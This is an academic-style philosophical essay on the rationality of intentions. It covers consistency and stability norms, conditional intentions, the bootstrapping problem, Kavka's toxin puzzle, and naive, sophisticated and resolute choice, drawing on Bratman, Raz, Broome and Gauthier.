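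It can still be sensible to play both games. Suppose each missile has an independent chance $p$ of being on course, and the machines shut down whenever both are. Playing one game wins the reward with probability $p$. Playing both wins with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

which is larger than $p$ whenever $p$ is between 0 and one half. If $p$ is 0.3, for example, playing both raises her chance from 0.3 to 0.42.

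Suppose she plays both and hits target 1 intentionally. If the Simple View is right, she intended to hit target 1. She was trying just as hard, and in the same way, to hit target 2, so she must have intended to hit that too. But she knew she couldn't hit both, so these two intentions would be inconsistent with her beliefs and she would be irrational. She isn't irrational, because playing both games was a reasonable strategy. Bratman concludes that she intended to hit neither target in particular, and that the Simple View is false.

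One way to save the Simple View is to exempt intentions about the present from the consistency norm. Bratman replies that the player might have planned the games that morning as part of her day, and her intentions remain part of that plan when she starts to play. A second defence is that the reward justifies having inconsistent intentions. But to get the reward she only needs to try for each target, which she can do without intending to hit each one.

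A defender could also say that she intentionally hit *one of the two* targets. That would be right if she had aimed a single gun at a close pair. But in Bratman's case each hand follows its own target, and she stops trying for target 1 because she sees that she has hit that target.

The example shows that strong consistency is a demand on intentions, not on attempts. People can sensibly try for two things they know they can't have together, just as they can sensibly want both. Whether someone also intends to get one of them depends partly on what else she rules out because of it. The example doesn't prove the norm, since a defender of the Simple View could reject the norm instead. Bratman credits Hugh McCann with an early version, in 1991, of the sceptical challenge to such norms. He answers that the norm rests on the use of intentions in coordination, so rejecting it has serious drawbacks.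 This seems right for plans that other people or later decisions depend on, but weaker for a game that is over in a minute.

Bratman leaves open what the player does intend. She might intend to try for each target, or to hit one of the two, or to hit target 1 if she can and target 2 if she can.

### If the meeting overruns

Suppose the traveller also has a meeting on Sunday that may run late, and he says, "If the meeting overruns, I'll take the night flight." Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, points out that such a sentence has two readings. He may be predicting that he will decide on the night flight if the meeting runs late, or he may have decided already, with the condition as part of what he intends. In the second case the norms apply to him now. He has to make sure there is a night flight and he can get a seat, and he can't make plans that would keep him from catching it.

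He also intends to fly home on Sunday, without any stated condition. This intention rests on background beliefs, for example that the airline will be operating and that nobody at home is ill. He would change his plans if he learned otherwise, but he has made no preparations for those cases.

He might also have a general personal policy, such as never taking the last flight before a working day. It covers a recurring kind of occasion, so it still applies after he has followed it once. Unlike a policy in an MDP, it doesn't specify what to do on any other kind of occasion. If the night flight is Sunday's last and he works on Monday, this policy conflicts with his conditional intention, and he has to make an exception or find another way home.

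The late meeting is a genuine condition by Davidson's test because it is a reason to take a later flight. "If there is a seat" fails the test, and according to Ferrero, Davidson thinks a speaker who adds such a clause is only warning the listener that he is more likely to fail than the listener might expect.

Ferrero makes the same distinction, calling the two kinds restrictive and enabling conditions, but he argues that enabling conditions also belong to the intention. An agent needs to keep track of them to know whether her plans fit together. The traveller's plans for the limousine and the friend clash because one requires him to be in the limousine that afternoon and the other requires him to be with his friend.

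The two kinds also differ in what the agent may do about them. In one of Ferrero's examples, from Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, Masetto intends to beat Don Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée, Zerlina, and meanwhile does his best to prevent the attempt. This is coherent. Similarly, the traveller can try to end the meeting on time, but he can't coherently intend to fly while throwing away the identity card he needs for boarding.

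This partly helps Davidson with the shopper who wanted two novels and knew that only one was in stock. If she intends to buy the longer novel at this shop today, the enabling condition is that the shop has it in stock, and her intention still clashes with her intention to buy the shorter one. But Ferrero allows an agent to turn an enabling condition into a restriction by limiting it, as when a suitor offers to marry someone if she consents *by next week*. The shopper can intend to buy the longer novel only if this shop has it today, and not to order it or look elsewhere if it doesn't. If she restricts her intention to buy the shorter novel in the same way, the two intentions no longer clash.

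### When the condition fails

Suppose the traveller intends to take the night flight if the meeting overruns, but it ends on time and he takes the evening flight. It is odd to say that he has carried out his intention. But he has carried it out if its content is the material conditional $C\supset A$, which is true whenever the condition $C$ is false. On that reading, a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing if he is alive tomorrow could carry out her intention by killing him. Ferrero doesn't rely on this example, because the nurse's professional duties might explain what is wrong with that. His main argument is that an unmet condition makes the intention moot, whereas carrying out an intention is an achievement, and no one achieves anything just because a condition isn't met.

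Bratman, in another footnote, had counted a conditional intention as realised when its condition is false. Suppose the traveller intends to take the evening flight if the meeting ends on time and the night flight if it doesn't. These intentions are obviously consistent, but he can never carry out both in Ferrero's strict sense, because only one condition will come true. Bratman's broad sense is therefore the right one for judging whether the intentions are consistent, and Ferrero's is the right one for describing what the traveller has accomplished.

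A pair of conditional intentions like this can still conflict before the traveller knows which condition holds. Suppose he has to give up his evening seat by four o'clock to get one on the night flight, but won't know until five whether the meeting will overrun. Then he can't keep both flights available and has to choose one before he knows which he will need. Ferrero makes the same point about Donna Anna, who intends to go to a party if and only if Don Ottavio goes, but may have to leave home before she can find out whether he is going.

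If Ottavio likewise intended to go only if Anna went, both could stay at home without either failing to do what they intended. In *Conditional intentions and shared agency*, Rachar nevertheless defends an account of collective intention as a combination of individual conditional intentions. On Bratman's account, by contrast, when two people share an intention to travel to Boston, each intends *that they travel together*, and each person's intention persists, other things equal, only as long as the other's does. The intentions therefore do not have to include this dependence as a condition.

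### Conditions that nobody mentions

Nobody intends to fly home whatever happens. Klass, a legal scholar, gives the example of a meeting he intends to go to. He doesn't intend to go if it is cancelled, nor does he expect to go if something more important comes up. The list of such exceptions has no obvious end. If they are all part of the intention, conditional and unconditional intentions seem to differ only in how people describe them.

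Ferrero largely accepts this. He thinks most intentions are conditional in their "deep structure", even if the agent never mentions or thinks of the conditions. When Masetto comes to believe that Don Giovanni has tried to seduce Zerlina, the condition stays in his intention as something he now takes for granted. If he discovers during the beating that he was mistaken, he no longer has to continue, whereas Ferrero argues that he would still have to if his intention had become unconditional.

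The philosopher Kirk Ludwig counts an intention as conditional only while the agent treats the condition as open. On Ferrero's reading, Ludwig thinks a distinct, unconditional intention arises once the agent takes the condition as settled. Masetto's belief about the seduction is then his reason for the new intention, not part of its content. If the belief turns out to be false, he loses that reason and should give up the intention.

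Bratman's theory makes Ludwig's view easier to accept, because a stable intention can still be revoked. The traveller can intend to fly, without any unstated condition about earthquakes, and still change his mind if there is one. Ferrero himself is seriously concerned that his account may make most intentions conditional. His account could also make the stability norm too easy to satisfy. If the traveller cancels on Saturday because he no longer feels like going, he might claim that he only ever intended to fly if he felt like it, and so never abandoned an intention. Ferrero can answer that a condition must be reflected in how the agent plans and in what he would say about other possibilities. The traveller's claim would be more believable if he had asked the hotel to hold his room for Sunday night, or had warned his spouse that he might not come.

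## Whether a mistaken decision gives a reason to carry it out

On Monday, Owen decides to buy a used sports car. His present car runs well and the sports car costs more than he can sensibly spend, so on the balance of reasons he should not buy it. He must make an offer by Friday to get it. It is now Thursday, and he has not thought about it since Monday.

Bratman's traveller had good reasons to fly home, so his plan and his reasons favoured the same steps. Owen's plan requires him to make an offer, but his reasons are against it. Suppose that keeping his old car is worth 10 to him and buying the sports car is worth 6. If deciding to do something gives a reason to do it, and that reason is worth 5, then buying the sports car is now worth 11. Owen would be right to buy it on Thursday even though he was wrong to decide on it on Monday, and only because he made that mistake. Even if a decision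 adds only 1, it would still make it right to carry out any mistaken decision where the alternative was better by less than 1.

The question of whether a mistaken decision gives a reason to carry it out is known as the bootstrapping problem. Rippon notes in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* that Bratman was discussing "bootstrap rationality" as early as 1981. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) gives the example of a would-be murderer, who cannot create a reason to poison someone by making it his goal to kill him. The goal gives him no reason at all to buy poison, not even a weak one that other reasons outweigh. John Broome argued for the same conclusion in *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001), and in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* (2005) he finds the opposite view "not credible".

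In *The Bootstrapping Objection*, Piller (2013) distinguishes several versions of the objection and argues that they all fail. A defender could also restrict the claim, so that a decision gives a reason only when the options were equally good. The restricted claim would still apply to the shopper with two bookstores, but Owen's decision would give him no reason to buy the car.

If Owen's decision adds nothing, though, he faces the same reasons on Thursday as on Monday, and it is unclear why rationality should require him to keep to it. Bratman (2016), in *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, asks why sticking to a plan is not "a kind of bad faith", Sartre's term for pretending that one is not free to choose. The answers differ partly in what they say about two versions of the case. In the first, Owen still believes that the new car is a good buy. In the second, he knew on Monday that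 he should keep his old car but decided to buy the new one anyway.

### Habits that pay on the whole

Bratman's early answer, in a passage from his 1987 book that Raz quotes, was that an agent's rationality depends on the processes that led to the intention and the action, and on the habits of thought behind them. On this view, Owen decided poorly because he reasoned badly on Monday, but he may still be right not to reopen the decision.

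Suppose that reviewing a decision lowers utility by 1, and that one decision in ten is a mistake like Owen's, which a review would correct for a gain of 4. Reviewing every decision would gain only 0.4 on average, so the habit of leaving decisions alone is better by 0.6 per decision. Owen would gain a net 3 by reviewing this decision, but he can't tell that it is a mistake without reviewing it.

In a review of Bratman's 2018 collection *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram compares this defence of planning with rule utilitarianism. A rule utilitarian may say that we shouldn't lie because a policy of honesty has good results. But if someone cares only about good results and knows that a particular lie would do good, keeping to the policy looks like "rule-worship". Similarly, an agent who knows that reconsidering would improve his choice but refuses to do it seems to worship his plan.

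This objection does not apply if Owen thinks the car is a good buy, because he does not know that reconsidering would help. But if he knew on Monday that it was a bad buy, he does not need to reconsider to find his mistake. A habit of leaving decisions alone unless one already knows they are wrong does better than a habit of always leaving them alone. So on the early view, he should drop the plan. That verdict seems right to me, but accepting it on these grounds means giving up the idea that plans have authority of their own. Bratman later concluded that the benefits of planning are a good reason to be a planner but do not fully explain the force of the norms in a particular case.

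The calculation also depends on how much time and effort thinking takes. If reviewing a decision took none, Owen would do better by reviewing all his decisions, unless other people were relying on him.

### Only the ordinary reasons

Raz argues that people can have instrumental reasons to do things that serve none of their own goals. In his example, Annabel cares only about her career, but she ought to feed her two-year-old child, so she has a reason to buy food. More generally, he holds that an undefeated reason to do something is also a reason to carry out any one of the available plans that would make it possible. Owen's reason to buy the sports car is defeated, so he has no reason to make an offer, whatever he intends.

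A decision can still change someone's reasons through its effects. If two films are equally good, deciding to see one doesn't change the case for the other, but buying a ticket for one makes it the better choice. Similarly, if Owen had paid a deposit on Monday that counted towards the price, he would have less left to pay, and buying the car might now be better than walking away.

Raz also considers a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows that she must make an offer to get it, and says that she has no intention of ever making one. He agrees that something has gone wrong, however good or bad the purchase would be, but he thinks the fault is in how she functions as an agent and gives her no reason to form an intention to make an offer. He compares her to someone with contradictory beliefs. A person who learns that some of her beliefs contradict each other knows that at least one is false,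 but not which one, and if she gave them all up, she might lose several true ones. For example, philosophers rightly keep believing the principles that generate the logical paradoxes while they look for the error.

Raz's "myth" is the idea that there is a special kind of reason or rationality. He does not deny that people can be bad at carrying out their decisions. He counts sticking with a conclusion, and re-examining it when appropriate, among a rational agent's abilities. If Owen never makes the offer because he can't follow through on anything, he is better off, but only by luck.

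Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational*, explains why a decision can feel as though it has authority. On his transparency account, the pressure we feel to be rational comes from the reasons we believe we have. The Owen who likes the car feels that he should make an offer because he thinks there are good reasons to buy it, whereas the Owen who knew better should feel pressure to give up the plan.

This account works less well when the agent believes his reasons favour neither option. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, uses Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. The young man thinks the values are not comparable. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight, without learning anything new. Nothing he believes about his reasons explains why he should have kept to his first choice.

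Raz would answer that there is nothing inherently wrong with changing course, although someone who does it every other day will be a less effective agent. He also allows that a worthwhile goal can affect a person's reasons, since buying a rare stamp has a point for a stamp collector that it lacks for other people. He repeats in *Instrumental Rationality*, a later reply to critics, that adopting the goal is not itself a reason. The young man's two goals are both worthwhile, so his decision to stay may give some later acts a point they would otherwise lack. Owen's plan is bad, so it does not give his later acts such a point.

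### Requirements on combinations of attitudes

Broome's solution depends on where one puts the word "ought". Compare two claims:

- If Owen intends to buy the car, he ought to make an offer.
- Owen ought (to make an offer if he intends to buy the car).

Under the first, Owen's bad decision is enough to make it true that he ought to make an offer. Philosophers call the second wide scope because "ought" governs the whole combination. Owen can comply with it by making an offer or by giving up the intention, and it doesn't settle which he ought to do. R. Jay Wallace defends a similar view.

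Raz objects that this still lets the reason in. If Owen has a reason to avoid intending the purchase without making an offer, then making an offer is one way of doing what that reason asks. So he has a reason to make an offer, and he has it because he made a bad decision. (Raz's step requires care. If a reason to feed a child were also a reason to feed the child or burn down the house, his step would yield a reason to burn down the house. He avoids this by rejecting the rule that would add the second alternative.)

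Broome can escape Raz's argument by denying its premise that a requirement of rationality is a reason. Broome (2007) considers whether the fact that rationality requires something is a reason to do it, or even implies that there is one, and finds no satisfactory argument for either. Owen can then ask why he should care about being rational, and Kolodny thinks there is no general answer.

The wide-scope requirement doesn't favour keeping an old decision, because Owen can satisfy it by dropping the plan. For stability, we would need a requirement that covers two times. For example, it might be that if Owen intends on Monday to buy the car, then by Thursday he must either still intend to buy it or have reconsidered. The young man in Sartre's example satisfies this requirement, since he reconsiders before he switches. Someone who loses an intention without reconsidering it violates the requirement.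 The requirement creates no reason to buy the car, but it doesn't specify when an agent should reconsider, and we would still need to know why rationality includes it.

Rules about combinations may also not be enough. Brunero argues in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency* that an agent with consistent intentions could still be irrational because he fails to reason from his ends to the means. Broome could accept this and add a standard for reasoning, but that would bring him close to Raz's view that the fault is in how the agent functions.

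### Intentions as beliefs

Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, defines cognitivism as the view that rational requirements on beliefs explain some of the requirements on intentions. Gilbert Harman observed that someone who intends to do something normally thinks he will do it, which is why it is a joke to say that one's retirement is taken care of because one plans to win the lottery. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya have also linked intention to belief about one's own action. The strongest version is in *Intending is Believing*, where Marušić and Schwenkler identify an intention with a belief, based on practical reasoning, that one will do something. For example, a student who thinks "I am going to fail this exam" because she hasn't studied is making a prediction, but if she thinks it because failing would impress someone she likes, she has an intention.

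According to cognitivism, if Owen intends to buy the car, he believes he will buy it. He also believes he will buy it only if he makes an offer. If he believes he will not make one, his three beliefs can't all be true. This contradiction gives him no special reason to buy the car, because he could resolve it by no longer believing he will buy the car. So cognitivism avoids bootstrapping and needs no separate norm for plans.

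Millgram reports Bratman's main objection that people can be wrong about what they intend. Suppose Owen intends to buy the car but has never formed an intention to make an offer. He falsely remembers forming one, so he expects to make the offer. His beliefs are now consistent, but his plan still lacks a necessary step. A cognitivist might answer that Owen's expectation rests on a mistake. But a clear memory can be good evidence even when it is false, so Owen may have no irrational belief that explains what is wrong with his plan.

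Wallace assumes only that a person who intends something believes it is possible. Someone who refuses to take the necessary means then falsely believes that he can still achieve his end. Raz asks why this should matter much. Such a belief usually does harm by making people waste effort on something impossible, but a man who takes no steps towards his end wastes none. The cognitivist also has to explain what is wrong with inconsistent beliefs. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz's objections are special cases of broader worries about whether any kind of coherence matters in itself.

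Cognitivism supports a requirement of consistency better than one of stability. Marušić and Schwenkler hold that if something is up to Owen, his own answer settles whether he will do it, and no evidence can settle it for him. So if he switches on Thursday from "I will buy it" to "I will keep my old car", his new belief can be just as true as the old one would have been, and he has never held both at once. Velleman can say more, because he thinks people have an intellectual drive to make sense of what they do, which favours carrying out past intentions. But that drive is a further motive, which an agent with perfectly consistent beliefs might lack.

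### Only present attitudes

Brian Hedden's time-slice theory does not require stability. In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), Hedden holds that what an agent ought rationally to believe or intend at a time depends only on her mental states at that time, so she is no more bound by her own past attitudes than by another person's. He holds this partly because he thinks rationality should not depend on who is the same person as whom, which is unclear in some imagined cases, such as when a person divides into two.

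On Thursday, Monday's decision is then like a note to Owen from a colleague. If he has forgotten his reasoning, the decision is some evidence that the car was a good buy, but it gives him no reason to buy it if he knows the reasoning was bad. As long as he still intends to buy the car, any requirement about present attitudes, including means-end coherence, applies to him.

Ferrero (2022), in *Agency and time*, describes a similar challenge by Chrisoula Andreou. If a person is a series of momentary agents, and rationality takes each agent's values as given, it is hard to see why the present agent should defer to the values of an earlier one. To answer Andreou, the planning theorist must show that the earlier self has some claim on the present one.

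The obvious objection is that choices that are each rational when made can add up to a failure. Sartre's young man might keep setting out for the front and turning back until the war is over, and so neither fight nor help his mother. A time-slice theorist can reply that at each moment he should consider how likely he is to turn back, since setting out is worth much less if he does. If he still fails, his earlier and later selves may be like two rational people who get in each other's way. I find this reply more convincing for the young man than for someone in the middle of a calculation. Reasoning takes time, and a person who changes her premises between one line and the next seems to reason badly even if her beliefs are consistent at every instant. Hedden could say that such faults belong to the process of reasoning and not to rationality, which would preserve his theory but narrow its subject.

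### Governing oneself over time

Bratman's later answer starts from the idea that people want to run their own lives. An agent governs herself at a given time when her choice fits what she stands for, which includes her values, policies and plans. To govern herself over time, she must do this at each stage, and the stages must also be connected. Bratman argues that, for a planning agent, the plan she is carrying out connects them.

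Bratman supports this with a comparison to acting with other people. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention, and each adjusts to the other so that the details fit. Similarly, someone might decide in the afternoon how to answer certain questions at an evening interview. In the afternoon she relies on still having the intention in the evening, and in the evening she fills in the details to fit what she worked out earlier. Metaphorically, he says, she is acting "together" with herself. The comparison is only partial because nothing she does in the evening can affect her afternoon, so her case is closer to that of several generations building a cathedral.

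When Sartre's young man changes his mind, each choice fits something he values, but he breaks the connection between his choices and so governs himself less over time than he would have by staying with his mother. Bratman adds that one of the ends of self-governing planners is to govern themselves over time. He wants this end to explain why they give weight to past decisions. He rejects a bare preference for steadfastness as the explanation, because that would be a concern with mere mental tidiness. The end favours sticking to a plan only if what the agent stands for now, including this end, would support doing so.

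If Owen still likes the car, he governs himself by buying it, though that doesn't make the purchase a good idea. Once he knows the decision was mistaken, whether he has a reason to carry it out depends on how much he cares about governing himself over time. Bratman says that a law student with conclusive reason to switch from criminal law to tort law would be stubborn to stay in criminal law. But if Owen's end of governing himself over time adds 5 to the value of carrying out Monday's decision, buying the car again totals 11 against 10, and the bootstrapping problem seems to have returned.

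Bratman limits this extra reason in two ways. First, it comes from an end that Owen already had, so deciding alone did not create it. Second, a plan can include the agent's later reflections on it. If Owen would look back on Thursday's decision with regret, given what he knew at the time, then following through does not fit with his later attitude, and the end does not support it. This condition matters mostly in cases of temptation, where the agent expects to regret giving in. The two limits seem to rule out disastrous decisions, but a small mistake that Owen would never regret could still become the right choice because he had decided on it.

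Millgram doubts that Bratman's argument can persuade the sceptics. If the argument is that people want to govern themselves and planning is a means to this, it relies on the principle that one should take the means to one's ends, which Raz rejects. Treating planning as a part of self-governance doesn't avoid the problem, because planning would still be a means to it. Bratman could appeal instead to the value of self-governance, but Millgram thinks he would then need to argue that it is valuable.

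Millgram also questions whether people have the end of governing themselves. Many enjoy stories about being swept away by passion, have children who disrupt their schedules, or rearrange lunch by phone at the last minute. Bratman can reply to the last point that plans have levels, so someone who changes the restaurant may still keep the plan to meet. This reply is less convincing for someone who never turns up. I think Millgram's best example is a battalion commander who lets others run his life. If he accepts an order but doesn't take the necessary means, he fails in the same way as someone who does this with a project of her own. It would be odd if the explanation of this failure applied only to people who want to govern themselves. Bratman could reply that soldiers rely on the commander, but that would again appeal to the benefits of planning.

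Millgram suggests that Bratman should instead argue that there may be no fact about where an agent stands on a question unless her plans are coherent. Coherence would then be a precondition of asking what it is rational for her to do. Bratman resists arguments of this kind because he wants to allow for agents who don't plan. In the earlier paper *Segmented Agency* (2013), Millgram attacked the idea that long-standing policies represent where a person stands because they hold her life together. He compared them to a book's covers, which hold the book together but may not match what it says. He also argued that people often have to leave one way of life for another because of events they couldn't have planned for, so a theory built on plans can be at most half of a theory of agency.

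### An agent without human needs

An agent might think instantly and without using resources, have nobody relying on it, and have no wish to govern itself over time. Bratman's early argument gives such an agent no reason to keep to its plans. The argument does apply to any bounded agent, human or not, and to any agent that others need to predict. The argument from self-governance applies only to planners who care about governing themselves, which may exclude some people. For Raz and Kolodny, a past decision matters only if it changed the agent's reasons. Hedden's theory would not require human beings to keep their plans stable either.

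Broome's requirement and cognitivism apply to the imagined agent if it has intentions. But they only require its plans to fit together at each moment, so it could replace the whole set a moment later. Velleman's drive would prevent this only in an agent that had the drive. Of the proposals considered here, only the requirement to keep an intention until one has reconsidered it would bind every agent that forms intentions. None of these philosophers' arguments explains why an agent with unlimited time to think should obey that requirement.

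## The toxin puzzle and the second glass of wine

Owen should never have decided to buy the car. In other cases the decision is the best one available, but the agent knows from the start that they will favour a different option if they compare them again when the time comes to act. Bratman thinks a rational agent should drop some of these plans, as in his standard example of a toxin, and keep others, as in his standard example of a drink at dinner.

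### A million dollars for an intention

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines an eccentric billionaire who puts a vial of toxin in front of someone, here called Ruth. Drinking it would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if a reliable brain scanner shows that, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money. The payment will reach her account hours before the time for drinking, and she is free to change her mind once she has it.

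This looks easy until she thinks about the afternoon. Suppose that the million is worth 100 to her and that the day's illness costs her 10. Let $m$ be 100 if she has been paid and 0 if she hasn't. In the afternoon,

$$U(\text{drink})=m-10,\qquad U(\text{don't drink})=m$$

Leaving the vial alone is better by 10 either way, because nothing she does in the afternoon can change $m$. She can work this out at midnight, so if she maximises utility at each moment and knows it, she expects not to drink. But she can't intend to do something she is sure she won't do. By reasoning backwards from the afternoon, she loses the million, although she would happily be ill for a day to get it.

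She might plan to form the intention at midnight and drop it in the morning. Kavka replies that she would then, at most, intend to intend. The contract forbids hypnosis, deliberate forgetting and creating new incentives, such as by hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't drink. She can't persuade herself that only people who drink get paid, since nobody has received the offer before.

Kavka argues that the prize gives Ruth a strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. Intentions respond to reasons for the action, much as beliefs respond to evidence, so a prize for having an intention doesn't produce it. Kavka refers readers to Davidson's "Intending" for an account close to his own, and the puzzle does support Davidson on this point. If intending to drink is judging that drinking is desirable, the prize doesn't help because it doesn't make drinking any more desirable. The shopper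 could settle on one of the two bookstores without judging it better, but Ruth can't settle on drinking so easily, because she judges it worse than not drinking.

### One glass or two

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) describes a diner who values both a pleasant dinner and productive work afterwards. He prefers one glass of wine to two, because a second would spoil his evening's work. But he knows that when the second glass is offered during dinner, he will briefly prefer to have two, just this once. He will later regret the second glass if he drinks it and be glad if he doesn't. He therefore adopts a policy of drinking only one glass, and Bratman asks whether he can rationally follow it when he is tempted.

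We can give Karl a third option, which is to stay at home, where there is no wine, and get his work done. The numbers below show how he ranks the three options before and after dinner, and how he ranks them during it.

```
RUTH
midnight               afternoon         utility
intend to drink ---+-- drink                90
                   +-- don't drink         100
don't intend ------+-- drink               -10
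                   +-- don't drink           0

KARL
before dinner          at dinner         before/after    during
go out ------------+-- one glass            10              6
                   +-- two glasses           4              8
stay at home                                 7              3
```

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether she will carry it out, and compares the remaining options again at each step. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and considers only the plans she expects to carry out. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and carries it out, even when a new comparison would favour abandoning it.

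If Karl is naive, he goes out intending to have one glass but has two, which he ranks as the worst of the three outcomes both before and after dinner. If he is sophisticated, he foresees the second glass and stays at home. If he is resolute, he goes out and stops at one.

The best plan Ruth can adopt at midnight, worth 90, is to drink the toxin, since nobody can adopt a plan of intending to drink and then not drinking. If she is naive, she adopts this plan without considering whether she will follow through, passes the scan, compares her options again after lunch and doesn't drink. If she is sophisticated, she never forms the intention, and if she is resolute, she forms it and drinks.

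| | Ruth | Karl (ranking before and after dinner) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 100 | 4 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 7 |
| Resolute | 90 | 10 |

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Part of his case is that sophisticated agents end up worse off by protecting themselves against their own later choices. Karl stays at home to avoid the second glass, yet even during dinner he would rank an evening out with one glass above an evening at home, by 6 to 3. Both of his rankings therefore place the resolute evening above the sophisticated one. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* quotes McClennen's description of weakness of will as a "sign of imperfect rationality".

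McClennen's opponents accept a principle called separability, which requires an agent to choose at each later point as if the decision problem started there. When the waiter arrives, Karl can no longer stay at home, so according to separability he should compare 6 with 8 and ignore the 3. McClennen rejects the principle because agents who follow it do worse by their own standards. Their doing worse is some evidence against separability, but the table shows why it can't be the whole argument. A naive Ruth does better than a resolute one, but she gets the extra 10 only because she failed to think about the afternoon, so it would be odd to conclude that she is more rational.

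Resolute choice can also look like ordinary maximisation applied to plans instead of single acts. This description fits Ruth well at midnight, when she chooses the plan worth 90 over the one worth 0. In the afternoon, though, comparative utility maximisation favours leaving the vial, while resolute choice favours drinking it. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou calls choosing against one's preferences "counter-preferential choice" and examines whether it can be rational as part of a beneficial way of deliberating. For Karl, even the instruction to choose the best plan is ambiguous, because his usual ranking favours one glass and his ranking at dinner favours two. A resolute Karl follows the earlier ranking, and he needs some reason for that beyond maximising over plans.

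Neither case fits an MDP with fixed rewards, where an agent loses nothing by choosing afresh at each step. The billionaire pays Ruth for what she is disposed to do later, so her reward depends on her plan as well as her actions. Karl's reward depends on his actions in the usual way, but his utilities change during dinner and then change back.

### Better off than without the commitment

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that Ruth can win the money and that she should still drink the toxin once she has won it. He argues from a case about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he will gain nothing by returning the help. If he judges each act only by its consequences, he won't return it,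 and his neighbour, knowing this, will refuse to help him. He would do better if he could sincerely assure his neighbour that he would return the help, even though he would then have to honour that assurance.

Gauthier therefore proposes instead that an agent should keep a commitment if keeping it leaves her better off than if she had never made it. Ruth gets 90 if she drinks and would have had 0 without the commitment, so she should drink. If she knows that she reasons in this way, she expects at midnight that she will drink, so she can form the intention.

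Gauthier responds to those who find this mad by suggesting another way of winning the money. Suppose Ruth could have herself tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin in the morning, and the billionaire accepted this as proof of her intention. She would surely think a miserable night and a day's illness worth enduring for a million dollars. Making up her mind to drink would get her the same money without the miserable night, so Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

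The couch example shows that it is rational for Ruth to ensure that she will drink. It doesn't show that drinking is rational if she is free to refuse, as Gauthier expects his critics to point out. They can add that people sometimes benefit from false beliefs, which doesn't make those beliefs any better supported. Gauthier rejects the comparison because a belief should be true, and the truth doesn't depend on how anyone reasons. He sees no similar standard for a single action, so he judges ways of deliberating by how well the agent's life goes when she uses them. A critic who thinks that Ruth's only reasons in the afternoon are the illness and the money already in the bank will say that there is such a standard. This seems to be the main disagreement, and the puzzle alone doesn't settle it.

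The test has odd results of its own. In another of Gauthier's examples, returning a neighbour's help will turn out to be worth 8 to the farmer with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, while getting no help is worth 5. Giving the assurance is worthwhile, since

$$0.8\times8+0.2\times0=6.4>5$$

But if he is unlucky and then keeps his word, he ends up worse off than if he had never given it, so under the test he doesn't have to keep it. The neighbour can foresee this. An assurance that holds only if the farmer is lucky is worth 8 to her, and not helping is worth 9, so she doesn't help and he gets 5.

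Threats also fail the test. Suppose one farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane unless the other keeps contributing. If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, so he can't rationally carry it out. If he knows this in advance, he can't sincerely make the threat either. Gauthier had earlier defended deterrence as rational, but he now thought that defence mistaken. (Kavka had also come to the toxin puzzle from a paper on deterrence, which dealt with conditional intentions.) Gauthier's remedy is to apply the test to general policies. A firm with a policy of retaliating against price-cutters can then rationally carry out a costly retaliation if the policy as a whole leaves it better off than having no such policy.

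Parfit (2001) objects that a commitment's past benefits can't justify any future loss. He imagines that he once acquired a disposition to ignore threats, and that he would have died some time ago without it. Now someone threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's view, he should refuse and die, because he has still gained from having the disposition. Ruth has less to lose, but her case has the same structure because she also receives the full benefit of her commitment before she has to give anything up for it.

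The test also gives no clear answer for Karl. By his usual ranking, he should keep the commitment, because keeping it gives him 10 and without it he would have had 7 at home or 4 with two glasses. By his ranking at dinner, keeping it gives him 6, and without it he might have had two glasses, which he ranks at 8. Gauthier mentions that people can reasonably change their minds when their values change, but he leaves such cases out of the essay.

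### Can Ruth simply decide more firmly?

Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, begins with a harmless version of the puzzle, which he takes from Howard Sobel. Someone offers you a nickel now if you now intend to hand him the red pencil in five minutes, and you keep the nickel whether or not you hand it over. Mintoff thinks a rational agent can obviously win the nickel. Before you decide, you have no reason to hand over the pencil, and doing so would be a slight bother. After you decide, he argues, handing it over must have become rational, because a rational agent doesn't intend to do irrational things.

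If you can win the nickel, why can't Ruth win the million? One answer is that reconsidering whether to hand over the pencil would be more trouble than handing it over. The ordinary case for stable intentions then covers the pencil but not a day of pain, because avoiding that is worth a moment's thought. This answer depends on thinking taking effort, so it wouldn't help an ideal agent, for whom it takes none, to win even the nickel.

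Sobel suggested that a person could make some decisions irrevocable by force of will, as if handcuffing herself to the stove to avoid answering the door. Mintoff replies that the resulting state isn't an intention, because someone in handcuffs may want very much to open the door, can't reconsider, and doesn't reason from the handcuffs to further steps. For ordinary agreements, such as taking thirty dollars now to mow a lawn over the next ten weeks, he thinks it safer to decide resolutely but revocably, so that one can change course on learning something new. He accepts that only an irrevocable decision seems likely to work for the toxin, but he denies that rational agents must be able to make one, just as they needn't be able to make all their beliefs true.

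Mintoff also rejects the suggestion that Ruth could win by valuing steadfastness for its own sake. Someone who takes Route 101 to San Francisco because she likes sticking to her decisions might stay on it after learning that Route 280 has become quicker, even if switching had no downside. He thinks the idea that commitments are themselves reasons, as in Gauthier's theory, deserves a closer look, but he does not defend it.

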